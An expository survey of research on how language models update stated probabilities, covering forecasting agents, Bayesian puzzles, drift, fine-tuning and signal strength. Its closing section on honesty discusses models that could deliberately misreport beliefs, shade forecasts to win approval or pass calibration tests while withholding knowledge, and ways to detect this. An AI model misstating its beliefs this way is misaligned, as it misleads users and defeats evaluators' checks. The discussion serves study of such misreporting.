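OpenAI has given April 2023 as one of two end dates for the model's training data. The model lost much of its accuracy relative to the Cleveland Fed after that date, even in the forecasts generated afterwards, which suggests that its earlier success depended on information in its training data.

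GPT-4 Turbo's real-time forecasts for the next 12 months also stayed nearly the same regardless of the month in which they were made. The model had no internet access and its prompt contained no new data except the date, so it had little basis for revising them, even though the result looks like extreme underreaction. The poor accuracy reflects a lack of information at least as much as poor use of it. When Alam and colleagues added the top ten Bing search results to the prompt, the forecasts changed more but didn't necessarily become more accurate.

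In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that could search the web. Four models made hourly forecasts of 16 US indicators before their official release, for target months from November 2025 to March 2026. The main score compares each agent with the Bloomberg consensus, the median forecast of a panel of economists, and gives more weight to indicators that usually move share prices. A score of 0 means the agent did as well as the consensus, and 1 means its forecasts were perfect. GPT-5 scored 0.004, effectively a tie, and the other three models scored between −0.028 and −0.122.

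Only two of the four models had a problem with stale forecasts. Qwen3-235B kept forecasting unemployment of 3.9% while the actual rate was 4.3% to 4.4%. Qwen3-80B's forecast for March inflation stayed between 2.6% and 2.7% while rising energy prices pushed the actual figure to 3.3%. GPT-5 had also forecast about 2.7%, but it moved to about 3% on April 8, when a report showed falling gasoline stocks and the Federal Reserve published minutes with warnings about inflation, and its last forecast was exactly 3.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to overshoot, once forecasting growth of 4.24% when the consensus was 2.8% and the result was 1.4%.

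All four agents could search for the same news, but Zhao and colleagues didn't record what each one looked up. A stale forecast could therefore mean that an agent never found the news or that it gave the news too little weight. All four also missed sharp reversals. In March, they forecast retail sales growth of 0.4% to 0.6%, while the consensus was 1.4% and the actual figure was 1.7%.

A later experiment gives a clearer measure of overreaction. In July and August 2026, Zhao and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone and as a team, in which one copy researched each figure, another checked it independently, and a third reconciled the two. They measured how far each setup departed from the consensus and how well those departures matched the actual surprises. Together these give the slope d from the reverse regression used for market prices, with the consensus in place of the price and no intercept.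 A d of 1 means the agent departs from the consensus by the right amount on average, and a d below 0.5 means it would have had a lower squared error by repeating the consensus. With the indicators weighted by their usual effect on share prices, d was about 0.9 for the team and −0.8 for the single agent. The single agent's departures were in the right direction 38% of the time, compared with 54% for the team, and were larger on average than the actual surprises. The team's departures were about a quarter as large as the single agent's, perhaps because reconciling two independent estimates averages out some of their errors.

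These figures are based on about a month of releases, so the exact slopes are very uncertain. The consensus forecasts for this experiment were on a public website, and the agent could have searched for them. If it saw them, its worse score suggests that it wasted information, as with market prices.

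## Problems where the correct update can be calculated

A simulated series has a best forecast because the researcher wrote the rule that generates it. Similarly, a probability puzzle has one correct answer, given by Bayes' rule, if it includes the prior (the probability before the evidence) and the likelihoods.

*Who is More Bayesian* (2025) tested ChatGPT on a classic puzzle of this kind. One bingo cage holds four balls marked N and two marked G, and a second holds three of each. A roll of 1 to 3 on a ten-sided die selects the first cage, and any other roll selects the second. Someone draws six balls from the selected cage, putting each one back, and gets three of each letter. The prior odds on the first cage are 3 to 7, and this result is 0.70 times as likely from the first cage as from the second. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 0.30 to 1, or a 23% probability that the balls came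 from the first cage.

### Grether's regression

A wrong answer to such a puzzle can come from misusing the prior, the evidence, or both. The economist David Grether separated the two by giving each its own weight:

log-odds of answer = α × log-odds of prior + β × log of likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule sets both weights to 1. The reasoner underweights the evidence if β is below 1 and overweights it if β is above 1. If α is below 1, the reasoner neglects the base rate.

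Suppose the prior is 50% and the evidence favors a claim by 4 to 1. The correct answer is 80%, but a model answers 67%. The log-odds of 67% are about 0.71 and the logarithm of 4 is 1.39, so β = 0.71/1.39, or about one half. This problem provides no information about α, because the log-odds of a 50% prior are zero.

If the same model gets the same evidence with a prior of 20%, the prior odds of 1 to 4 cancel the evidence, and the correct answer is 50%. If the model answers 67% again, α must be 0, which means the model ignores the prior completely and gives the evidence half its proper weight. A tester who saw only the second problem would find the answer too high and might conclude that the model overreacts to evidence. The tests that Akke and colleagues used on laboratory data could not distinguish base-rate neglect from overreaction to evidence.

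The regression fails when a model is certain, because the log-odds are then infinite. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated a set of psychology experiments with GPT-4o and Claude. In one, the models' answers were close to those implied by their own priors and likelihoods. In another, 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite, because the model had assigned zero probability to seeing the evidence if the claim was false. Bayes' rule then requires an answer of 100% whatever the prior, so these cases can't show how a model weighs a prior against evidence.

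### Taking the likelihoods from the model

Most evidence doesn't come with stated likelihoods, so *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) measures them in the model itself. In one example, the text introduces a conversation about literature and continues "My favourite author is". The researchers recorded the token probabilities of "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare", then recorded them again after inserting the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" before that phrase. The observed update is the change in the log-odds between the two authors.

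To calculate the expected update, they put each author's name first instead and measured how likely the model was to write "social observers" after it. The log-odds should have moved by the logarithm of the ratio of these two likelihoods.

Across 6,460 comparisons, the correlation between expected and observed updates ranged from about 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for a 15-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. This correlation rose steadily with model size, and its correlation with the logarithm of parameter count was 0.906.

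However, a correlation does not measure the size of the updates. A model that always moved half as far as it should would still have a correlation of 1. The slope of observed on expected updates does measure size, and it equals Grether's β if α is fixed at 1. It was between 0.30 and 0.48 in the ten models listed, so by this measure all ten updated too little. Larger models usually had higher slopes, but the largest GPT-2 had a slightly lower slope than the smallest.

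Imran and colleagues do not know why the slopes are so low. They found that the slope was lowest where the evidence was improbable text, which suggests a problem with the measurement. The probability of a long phrase is the product of many token probabilities, and some of these depend on style rather than on what the phrase implies about an author. If this adds random noise to the expected updates, it lowers the slope.

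The correlation limits how much of the slope's shortfall from 1 noise can explain. If all the scatter came from noise in the expected updates, the true slope would be the measured slope divided by the squared correlation. For the 15-billion-parameter Qwen, this is 0.482/0.743², or about 0.87, so noise could account for most of the shortfall but not all of it. For the smallest GPT-2, the same calculation gives about 1.5, so its low slope is not evidence of underreaction.

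These were base models, trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. Imran and colleagues also used token probabilities throughout, so their results may not apply to the probabilities that a chatbot states.

### What reasoning and code change

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested newer models' stated probabilities in worlds of fictional proteins with measurable attributes. The prompt gave the model the prior, the distribution of each attribute for each protein, and the results of the experiments so far. The model had to state the probability of each protein. Because the proteins didn't exist, it couldn't recall anything about them.

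In one small example, four proteins are equally likely before an experiment measures an attribute and gives a reading of −1.47. This attribute has a mean of −0.78 and a variance of 0.43 for Xylocorein, and a mean of 0.94 and a variance of 0.81 for Nebulase. The reading is about 29 times as likely for Xylocorein as for Nebulase, and it practically rules out the other two proteins. The correct probabilities after the reading are 96.7% for Xylocorein and 3.3% for Nebulase.

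When Gemma-4-31B answered immediately, it correctly excluded two proteins and favored the right one of the remaining two. But it gave those two 64.3% and 35.7%, an evidence weight of only 0.59/3.37, or about 0.17. When it reasoned first, it applied the formula to each protein and got exactly the right answer.

The full test had eight proteins, six possible experiments and 40 runs. None of the five models was accurate without reasoning. The stronger ones often identified the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability, and the weaker ones did no better than guessing. The models also chose which experiment to run next, and their inaccurate updates led them to choose poorly. By the end, they gave the true protein a probability that was on average more than 30 percentage points lower than the one a program using Bayes' rule gave it.

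The main measure of error was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how far one distribution is from another. Like the squared differences in the EvolveCast study of news, it doesn't show whether the models updated too little or too much. The Xylocorein example is an underreaction, but one example can't establish a general tendency.

With reasoning, the error nearly disappeared. The remaining mistakes were arithmetic errors and answers that were cut off. Filbry and colleagues also had the models play Twenty Questions, guessing an animal from yes-or-no answers. No outside likelihoods exist for that game, so the researchers used each model's own. Reasoning helped there too, and Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent with its own likelihoods for up to ten questions.

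They then made the protein problem too complicated for a formula. The usual solution is to simulate many cases and count how often each protein produces the observed results. The table shows one such problem, given to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Protein | Correct | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36% | 10% | 55% | 37% |
| Glycorectin | 22% | 1% | 45% | 21% |
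| Luminase | 16% | 4% | 0% | 15% |
| Somatoplexin | 26% | 85% | 0% | 27% |

When Gemini could not run code, it recognized that it needed a simulation, described one, and reported results from it anyway. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it replaced whole distributions with their averages and ruled out two proteins that together had a 42% chance of being the right one. This mistake is particularly bad in a series of experiments, because later evidence cannot raise a probability of zero. When it could run code, Gemini wrote a correct simulation.

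So a current model can apply Bayes' rule almost perfectly if the prompt contains the numbers and the model has time to calculate. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026) also found that models' stated probabilities were close to the Bayesian ones in an investment experiment, even when irrelevant pictures changed which investment the models chose. But most forecasting questions don't come with likelihoods, so a model has to judge for itself how strong a piece of news is, and skill at arithmetic doesn't help with that.

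### Drift without new evidence

A second kind of test requires no likelihoods because there is no evidence to weigh. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) asked whether models that pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt do so by Bayes' rule, as several theories had proposed. For instance, they showed a model 50 tosses of a biased coin and had it continue the list. A model can't learn anything about a coin from tosses it has made up. By the martingale property, the share of heads, averaged over many continuations, should therefore be the same at the hundredth invented toss as at the first.

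Most of the models passed when the continuation had 25 tosses, with GPT-4 as the main exception, but more failed when it had 100. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve instead of coin tosses, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. Falck and colleagues concluded that the models were not Bayesian.

The difference between short and long lists may arise because, as Falck and colleagues point out, a small chance of going wrong at each step adds up. If a model has a 1% chance of leaving the pattern at each toss, it will do so in 22% of lists of 25 tosses and in 63% of lists of 100. A model could be very close to Bayesian at every step and still fail over a long list. The models were also early ones, from the GPT-3, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral families.

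In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim and colleagues applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They told a model to answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in context, and recorded the token probability of each option at every step. Llama-3.1-8B's average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

The drift shrank when the researchers first collected a few separate answers to the question and put them in the prompt. It shrank further when they trained the model to remove it. For this training, they ran many continuations to estimate what the model would predict several answers later, held that estimate fixed, and trained the model to make its earlier predictions match it.

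This training doesn't use the correct answers, so it can make a mistaken belief stable as easily as a sound one. Its effect on calibration was mixed. On a set of science questions, the calibration error was 0.125 when the original model answered once. After training, it was 0.085 with five earlier answers in the prompt and 0.194 with one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that less drift doesn't guarantee better calibration.

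### Training on Bayesian answers

Another option is to train a model on the output of a Bayesian calculation. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, studied models that other researchers had trained to recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights to a user and is then told which one the user prefers. The user's tastes in price, duration, stops and departure time stay the same, so the model can infer them from earlier choices.

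The researchers compared three versions of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The version without further training agreed with a Bayesian program about a third of the time, no better than guessing. The version trained on the users' true choices agreed 69% of the time, and the one trained on the program's recommendations agreed 84%.

Training on the user's true choices worked less well because, in the early rounds, those choices depend partly on tastes that nobody could yet have inferred. The Bayesian recommendation reflects only what the evidence so far supports. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen on the best possible forecasts for the same reason.

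The Bayes-trained version also made more sensible mistakes. When it was wrong, it gave the program's second choice an average probability of 52% and the program's last choice 17%, compared with 48% and 26% for the version trained on true choices.

Training can also aim for weights other than 1. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, wanted models to imitate people who reason imperfectly, so they needed control over α and β. Their evidence came from trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. Large models could roughly follow an updating rule described in the prompt, but small ones could not. Reinforcement learning on a mixture of rules, including Grether's, reduced the small models' errors by 26.5% for weights absent from training.

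The court transcripts contain no likelihoods, so Cheng and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the strength of each piece of testimony. Crowdworkers largely agreed with its ratings. A model trained this way learns to apply a formula to evidence whose strength another model has judged. If Gemini overrates eyewitness testimony, the trained model will probably do so too.

### Weak and strong evidence

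Grether's regression gives one evidence weight for all the problems in a test, but in people the weight depends on how strong the evidence is. Augenblick and colleagues showed 500 people a card from either a green deck, which had more spades than diamonds, or a purple deck, which had more diamonds. The participants then gave the probability that the card came from each deck. The researchers varied the strength of the evidence over 16 levels, from almost useless to very strong, by changing the mix of cards in the decks.

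Write S for the size of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. In the earlier version of the paper, Augenblick and colleagues estimated that people respond as if the strength were

0.88 × S^0.76

Because the exponent is below 1, perceived strength rises more slowly than true strength. With a prior of 50%, the formula implies the following answers.

| Correct answer | Implied human answer | Evidence weight |
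|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | 1.9 |
| 55% | 56% | 1.3 |
| 64% | 64% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 76% | 0.8 |
| 90% | 83% | 0.7 |
| 99% | 94% | 0.6 |

People overreact to evidence that should move them to less than 64%, and underreact to anything stronger. Earlier researchers mostly missed this overreaction because of the problems they chose. A survey of 21 papers with about 500 experimental treatments of this type contains no single signal that should have moved a person from 50% to less than 60%. It concluded that underreaction was by far the more common error.

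Augenblick and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that people can easily tell which way evidence points but have only a rough idea of its strength. Someone who knows their estimate is rough will sensibly adjust it toward the strength of typical evidence, which raises the estimate for weak evidence and lowers it for strong evidence. A person with no idea of the strength would always update by the same amount. Consistent with this explanation, the errors were larger among people who scored badly on a reasoning test and smaller among those with more practice at the task.

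The pattern also appears outside card puzzles. In another experiment, 500 basketball fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter of a game, which are weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth. Prices of options on the S&P 500 share index moved more than the fall in uncertainty justified until about two weeks before the options expired. After that, they moved by the right amount or too little.

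No study seems to have found this full pattern in language models. *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* comes closest. Ilanyan and Jain had Llama-3.1-70B play two-player poker, asked it 1,084 times for its beliefs about the opponent's hand, and compared these with a Bayesian calculation that took the opponent's actions into account. The model's updates were three to six times too large and nearly constant in size, and their correlation with the correct updates was only about 0.06.

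Augenblick and colleagues would expect someone with no idea how strong the evidence is to make updates of constant size. But that person would still know which direction to update, and nearly all of their participants did update in the right direction. Llama's correlation was 0.06, so it may often have updated in the wrong direction. Random variation in its replies could also explain the result, since it would produce large changes unrelated to the opponent's play. Ilanyan and Jain could check this by asking Llama for each belief several times.

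How far a model updates can depend on the direction of the evidence as well as its strength. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment as patient evidence* (2026) gave models matched signs that a patient was getting better or worse and asked for the risk that the patient would need ventilation. Bad news moved the estimates further than good news at all three strengths of evidence. Part of the reason could be that a risk of 20% can rise by 80 percentage points but fall by only 20. To account for this, the researchers measured each change as a share of the largest possible change in that direction. The difference remained for moderate and strong evidence. With strong evidence, bad news produced the larger relative change in 67% of cases and good news in 27%.

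This adjustment isn't quite right, because Bayes' rule does not imply equal relative changes. If a patient's risk is 20%, evidence of 4 to 1 in favor raises it to 50%, which is 38% of the distance to 100%. Equally strong evidence against lowers it to 6%, which is 71% of the distance to 0%. A rational doctor would therefore show a larger relative response to good news about low-risk patients. The models instead showed a larger relative response to bad news, most strongly for the patients with the lowest predicted risk, so the bias toward bad news in that group is probably larger than reported.

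### Can signal strength explain the opposite results?

The human tendency to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence might explain the conflicting findings about language models. Models appear to overreact to laboratory results, which are weak evidence. The reading that identified Xylocorein was strong evidence, and a model that answered immediately underreacted to it.

Igoe and colleagues also found that models overreacted to biological evidence, updating more than the outcomes justified. They revealed up to 16 experimental results one at a time and recorded how far each one moved a model's log-odds. They then grouped cases with similar starting probabilities and checked whether the hypotheses' odds of being true differed by as much as the updates implied. For example, if a result raised the model's odds fourfold in one group, the hypotheses in that group should have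 four times the odds of being true as those in a group where the result changed nothing. Training on outcomes brought the updates closest to the right size in the version of Ibis0 that answers immediately.

The models also misjudged which results were relevant. In the drug data, all of them gave too little weight to results from other drugs that work in the same way, and all except Ibis0 gave too much weight to summaries of a drug's effect on the whole genome. A model can therefore overreact to one piece of evidence and underreact to another in the same question, for reasons unrelated to the strength of the evidence.

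Other results don't fit the explanation. Much of the evidence that Imran and colleagues used was weak, such as a preference for "character-driven narratives", yet the measured updates were too small. EvolveCast also reported underreaction to single headlines, which are usually weak evidence, although its measures were unreliable.

Some of the disagreement may come from the design of the regressions. Imran and colleagues regressed the model's update on the expected one, while Igoe and colleagues in effect regressed the outcome on the model's update. Random noise in the variable on the right-hand side flattens the line in both cases, but a slope below 1 counts as underreaction in the first design and overreaction in the second.

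Suppose a model's updates are correct on average and the correct updates have a variance of 1. If noise with a variance of 0.25 affects the expected updates in the first design, the slope will be 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and the model will seem to underreact. If the same amount of noise affects the model's own updates in the second design, the slope will again be 0.8, but the model will seem to overreact.

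A tester could separate these explanations by varying only the strength of the evidence, using one model and one type of question, and asking for each probability several times to correct for noise. The evidence should not state likelihoods, because a reasoning model would use them to calculate the answer. The basketball experiment is a good template because the same basket is weak evidence early in the game and strong evidence late, and statistical models of past games give a reasonable estimate of the correct update. If the model's evidence weight falls from above 1 in the first quarter to below 1 in the fourth, differences in the strength of the evidence could explain at least some of the conflicting results.

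## What a failed test says about honesty

A model can make predictable errors because it misjudges the evidence and faithfully reports its judgment, or because it judges the evidence well but reports something else. The tests described so far can't be used to distinguish these causes, because they compare stated probabilities with outcomes, other forecasts or Bayes' rule rather than with the model's beliefs.

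### Belief and report

A forecaster is honest about a probability if it states the probability it holds. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, use the same standard for economists, whose honest forecast is the average outcome they expect given their information. Write b for the probability the forecaster holds and p, as before, for the one it states. Then

Y − p = (Y − b) + (b − p)

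Y − b is the error in the belief, and b − p is the gap between belief and report. Honesty requires b − p to be zero, while calibration and efficiency depend only on the sum of the two terms, Y − p. A forecaster can therefore be honest or well calibrated without being both.

Suppose a tester studies four rain forecasters and records that each forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain with cloud and a 40% chance without. The correct probabilities are 80% and 20%.

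| Source of the error | Probability held, with cloud / without | Why the record shows 60% / 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Poor inference | 60% / 40% | The forecaster says what it believes |
| Misreporting | 80% / 20% | The forecaster understates what it knows |
| Noise | 80% / 20% | A third of replies give the wrong one of the two numbers, and the tester averages the replies |
| Coarse answers | 80% / 20% | The form offers only "likely" and "unlikely", which the tester codes as 60% and 40% |

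The Mincer-Zarnowitz regression gives an intercept of −1 and a slope of 3 for all four, and more mornings of data won't distinguish them. Better measurement can rule out some explanations, since examining single replies would reveal the noise and a finer scale would remove the coarseness. But poor inference and misreporting would still look identical, because those two forecasters give the same forecast every morning.

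Rounding and random slips also create a gap between b and p, though few people would call them dishonest. The definition assumes that b exists, which philosophers dispute for language models. Researchers usually avoid this dispute by asking whether a single probability can explain a model's other behavior.

### Passing the tests by saying 50%

Passing is also weak evidence of honesty. Suppose a model can distinguish events with a 90% chance from an equal number with a 10% chance, but always reports 50%. Half of the events happen, so the model is calibrated. It never revises, so its probabilities are a martingale with no excess movement. Reporting 90% and 10% would have lowered its Brier score from 0.25 to 0.09, but a tester who doesn't know that the model can distinguish the events could attribute the higher score to hard questions.

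Only a test against information that the model certainly has can show that its stated probabilities leave out something it knows. If W is the fact that separates the likely events from the unlikely ones, the errors average +0.4 for one group and −0.4 for the other. The tester can put W in the prompt or, if W should be in the training data, ask a separate question to check that the model knows it.

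Even then, the model may have failed to work out what the fact implied. To show that the model drew the conclusion but withheld it, the tester needs to find other behavior that depends on that conclusion. For example, a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every morning but takes an umbrella only when there are dark clouds evidently knows that dark clouds make rain more likely.

Milder vagueness also passes a calibration test. A forecaster who believes 70% half the time and 90% the other half, but always says 80%, is calibrated but leaves out which of the two they believed.

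### When a rational forecaster misstates

Economists assumed that professional forecasters were competent and asked whether biased forecasts might benefit them. Zellner (1986) pointed out in *Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts* that the best forecast is often biased, so bias doesn't prove irrationality.

The simplest reason is that errors in one direction may cost more. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, multiply the squared error by α when the forecast is too low and by 1 − α when it is too high. For a yes-or-no event, a forecaster who holds b then minimizes the expected cost by stating

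log-odds of p = log-odds of b + log(α/(1 − α))

If α is 0.2, the loss for forecasting too high is four times the loss for forecasting too low, and the stated odds are a quarter of the believed odds. A belief of 80% is reported as 50%, and a belief of 20% as 6%. Every report shifts by the same amount on the log-odds scale, so Platt scaling would give a slope of 1 and an intercept of 1.39. An honest mistake about the base rate would produce the same result, and so would balancing the questions, as in the biology test.

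Elliott and colleagues examined 108 participants in a long-running survey of US forecasters. Ninety underpredicted the growth of nominal output on average. The standard test rejected unbiasedness for 29 at the 5% level, when chance would produce about five. Once they allowed overprediction and underprediction to carry different losses, the rejection rate fell to about 5%, and the loss from overprediction had to be only modestly larger. They caution that the test has little power with so few forecasts per person. Letting the ratio of losses vary also makes the test easier for irrational forecasters to pass.

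Unequal penalties for overprediction and underprediction can hide biased beliefs as well as make unbiased beliefs look biased. Suppose a forecaster always overestimates the odds of rain fourfold, believing the chance is 94% when it is really 80%, and 50% when it is really 20%. If overprediction is penalized four times as heavily as underprediction, the forecaster will report exactly 80% and 20%. Those reports would pass every test, although the beliefs are wrong and the reports don't match them.

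A tester could try to estimate the forecaster's loss function, which sets how heavily each error counts, from the forecasts. Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer (2005) proposed this method in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, but Grolmusz (2023) describes a serious identification problem with it, meaning that the data may not determine the loss function. Patton and Timmermann derived tests that work without knowing the loss function, but these need assumptions about how the outcomes arise.

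Reputation is another motive. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, clients judge a forecaster's skill by comparing the forecast with what happens. Suppose everyone expects growth of 2%, and a forecaster has a private reading of 4% that deserves half the weight. The honest forecast is 3%, and clients who expect honesty would infer the 4% reading from it. But the forecaster expects growth to be 3%, so they would look more skillful if clients inferred a reading of 3%. To lead clients to that inference, the forecaster would forecast 2.5%. A Mincer-Zarnowitz regression on such forecasts would have a slope of 2, the usual sign of underreaction.

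Clients who know that forecasters shade their forecasts will correct for it, so shading stops working. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that forecasters then become imprecise rather than honest, for example by saying 80% whether they believe 70% or 90%. These forecasts are uncorrelated with their own errors, so they pass the regression test even though they omit some of what the forecaster knows.

A contest with one prize has the opposite effect, because a correct forecast is worth more when few rivals made it. Contestants therefore put too much weight on their private information, which looks like overreaction. A forecaster may also just want the audience to expect a high or low number. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines this motive with the other two in one model. The theory of reputation has some experimental support. In *Looking into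 Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani found that people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, as the theory predicts.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. In Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu's *Forecasting with Feedback* (2026), a policymaker reacts to the forecast by an amount the forecaster can't fully predict. Suppose inflation will be 4 points above target if nobody acts, and the central bank is equally likely to do nothing or to lower inflation by twice the forecasted overshoot. A forecast of 2 points above target is unbiased, because the result will be 4 or 0, but its mean squared error is 4. A forecast of 1.6 leads to 4 or 0.8, so it is too low by 0.8 on average, but its mean squared error is 3.2 because a lower forecast makes the bank's response less variable. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu suggest that this might help explain the Federal Reserve staff's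 inflation forecasts, whose Mincer-Zarnowitz slope was near 1 in the late 1980s and negative by the mid-2000s.

### Training on human approval

AI companies train chatbots partly by having people compare answers and making the kind they prefer more likely. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) cites earlier findings that people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, and that the models companies train to predict these ratings also favor agreement. None of the economists studied language models, so we can only infer which of the motives they describe this training could create.

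Reputation looks like the closest match, but with a weaker check on the forecaster. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, clients eventually see the outcome, which limits how far a forecaster can stray from an honest report. Someone rating an answer about next year usually can't see the outcome and can only compare the answer with their own opinion. The answer that earns the most approval may then be the one that matches what the rater already thinks.

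Raters could also create unequal penalties by punishing a false alarm about cancer more than false reassurance, or the reverse. The direction of the bias would probably vary by subject, so a test that pools subjects might find no average bias. Choosing the better of two answers is a small contest, but exaggeration helps in the economists' contest only because the outcome sometimes proves a bold forecast right, so a leaderboard of resolved questions is a closer match. Feedback is the least likely of these motives to come from approval training, because raters normally score a forecast before anyone has acted on it.

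Training may also change the model's belief along with its report. A model rewarded for agreeing with people might start treating their opinions as strong evidence, then honestly report the resulting belief. That would be poor inference rather than dishonesty, and it would need a different remedy.

### Comparing probabilities with decisions

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the umbrella test. They gave medical cases to four model configurations and asked for the probability of a condition, such as structural heart disease. In a separate session, the model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability reflects all the model's information about the patient's condition, the decision shouldn't help predict the condition once the probability is known.

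Adding the decision helped in all 16 combinations of model and dataset, and recalibrating the probabilities didn't change this. For the stronger models, DeepSeek R1 and two settings of GPT-5, it reduced the squared prediction error by only 5% to 6% on average, and some of those averages could be due to chance. For Llama 4 Scout the reduction was 15%.

The decisions therefore contained information missing from the stated probabilities, but this isn't evidence of concealment. If a stated probability and a decision are both noisy readings of one belief, each will contain information the other lacks. Rounding has the same effect, since a model that reports beliefs of 76% and 84% as 80% may still decide differently in the two cases. Passing the test wouldn't have proved honesty either, because, as Yamin and colleagues acknowledge, a sophisticated agent could deliberately misreport and still pass.

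The separate sessions matter because a decision made in one may follow from a different belief than the probability stated in another. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* had two models reason about a case several times and asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

The cases came from kidney-disease screening, the hidden-role game Werewolf and social-science experiments. For weak models, the belief the study inferred from many responses was a better guide than a single stated probability, but for the best models it added little to the stated probability.

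The inferred belief alone can't reveal uniform misreporting, because the method uses the stated probabilities to set its scale, but the model's decisions can. Some prompts told the model to act if the probability was above a threshold between 5% and 33%. If a model believed 20% but said 10%, it would appear to act at 10% when told to act at 20%. Of the three models the study plotted, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to acting at the instructed thresholds, which is some evidence against heavy misreporting in that range. Weaker models were further off, and often acted only at a higher probability when the same choice was framed as a bet.

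A more direct check for unequal costs is to change only the costs. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues did this with six small models and 200 cases in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026). In one case, a student has passed no courses, and the model must decide whether to offer academic support. Unneeded support costs 100 and missing a dropout costs 1,000, so the model should offer support if the probability of dropping out is at least 100/1,100, or 9.1%. The costs don't affect whether the student will drop out. Yet the models stated different probabilities when the prompt mentioned costs, and they often made choices that contradicted the probabilities they had just stated.

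Some change is inevitable because replies vary at random. If single replies have a standard deviation of 10 points, one reply and the average of five others will differ by about 9 points on average even if the costs have no effect. Yamin and colleagues measured this noise and reported the change beyond it. Their measure uses absolute changes, though, so it doesn't show whether the models shifted their probabilities to avoid the costlier error, as Elliott and colleagues' forecasters would. Either way, the probability a model states when given the costs is a worse guide to how it judges the evidence than the one it states without them. Training the models to keep their original probabilities made them much more consistent, including on subjects not covered in the training.

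### Comparing probabilities with bets

Economists often trust bets more than words because bets have consequences. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for probabilities on open Metaculus questions. They then showed each model the market's probability and asked it to bet. A model that gives an event a 70% probability when the market's probability is 60% should bet that the event will happen.

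Each model bet at most 79% of the time on the side its stated belief favored, and the GPT models usually bet on the other side. Most models could bet correctly on artificial problems such as a coin toss, so they had some grasp of the task. Their choices were also fairly stable when the researchers changed the formula for valuing winnings.

However, the models saw the market's probability only when they bet, and a sensible forecaster would adjust its estimate toward that probability. Suppose a model estimates 70%, sees a price of 90% and revises its estimate to 88%. It should still bet against the event, but the gap has shrunk from 20 points to 2, so a small random variation in its judgment could make it bet the other way. The prompt also described the market as fair, which could imply that no bet was worth making. And the bets had no real consequences for the models, so the usual reason for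 trusting bets doesn't apply. The bets measure belief after the models have received more information, and there is little reason to think they measure it better than the stated probabilities do. Asking for the probability again after showing the price would make the comparison much fairer.

### Comparing words with internal readings

Researchers with access to a model's activations can try to read its beliefs without asking it. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had three open models play games with hidden information, such as an opponent's strategy or private card. They trained probes to predict the hidden fact from the activations and also asked the models to state it. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers in four of five comparisons.

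They also compared changes in both readings with the changes that Bayes' rule required. In early rounds, the internal readings followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the words did. But the correlation fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 in the simplest game and by the third turn in the others. In the simplest game, the internal readings of Llama 3.1 70B also changed by about the right amount at first, but later changed too little.

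The probes' greater accuracy does not by itself show that the models had better estimates than their verbal answers expressed, because Sobotka and colleagues trained the probes on the true answers. A probe trained this way finds the most accurate information that a simple formula can extract, whether or not the model uses it. The training also corrects any bias in scale, much as Platt scaling does. A fairer comparison would first rescale the verbal answers using the same training data.

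Two other results help show whether the models used this information. In the simplest game, the best response to the probe's reading would have earned more than the model's own play about 95% of the time. When the researchers pushed the activations toward a different reading, the model's play moved in the expected direction in only about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. The probes may therefore be a better guide to the truth, and to what information is present, than to what the model believes, if a belief is something the model acts on.

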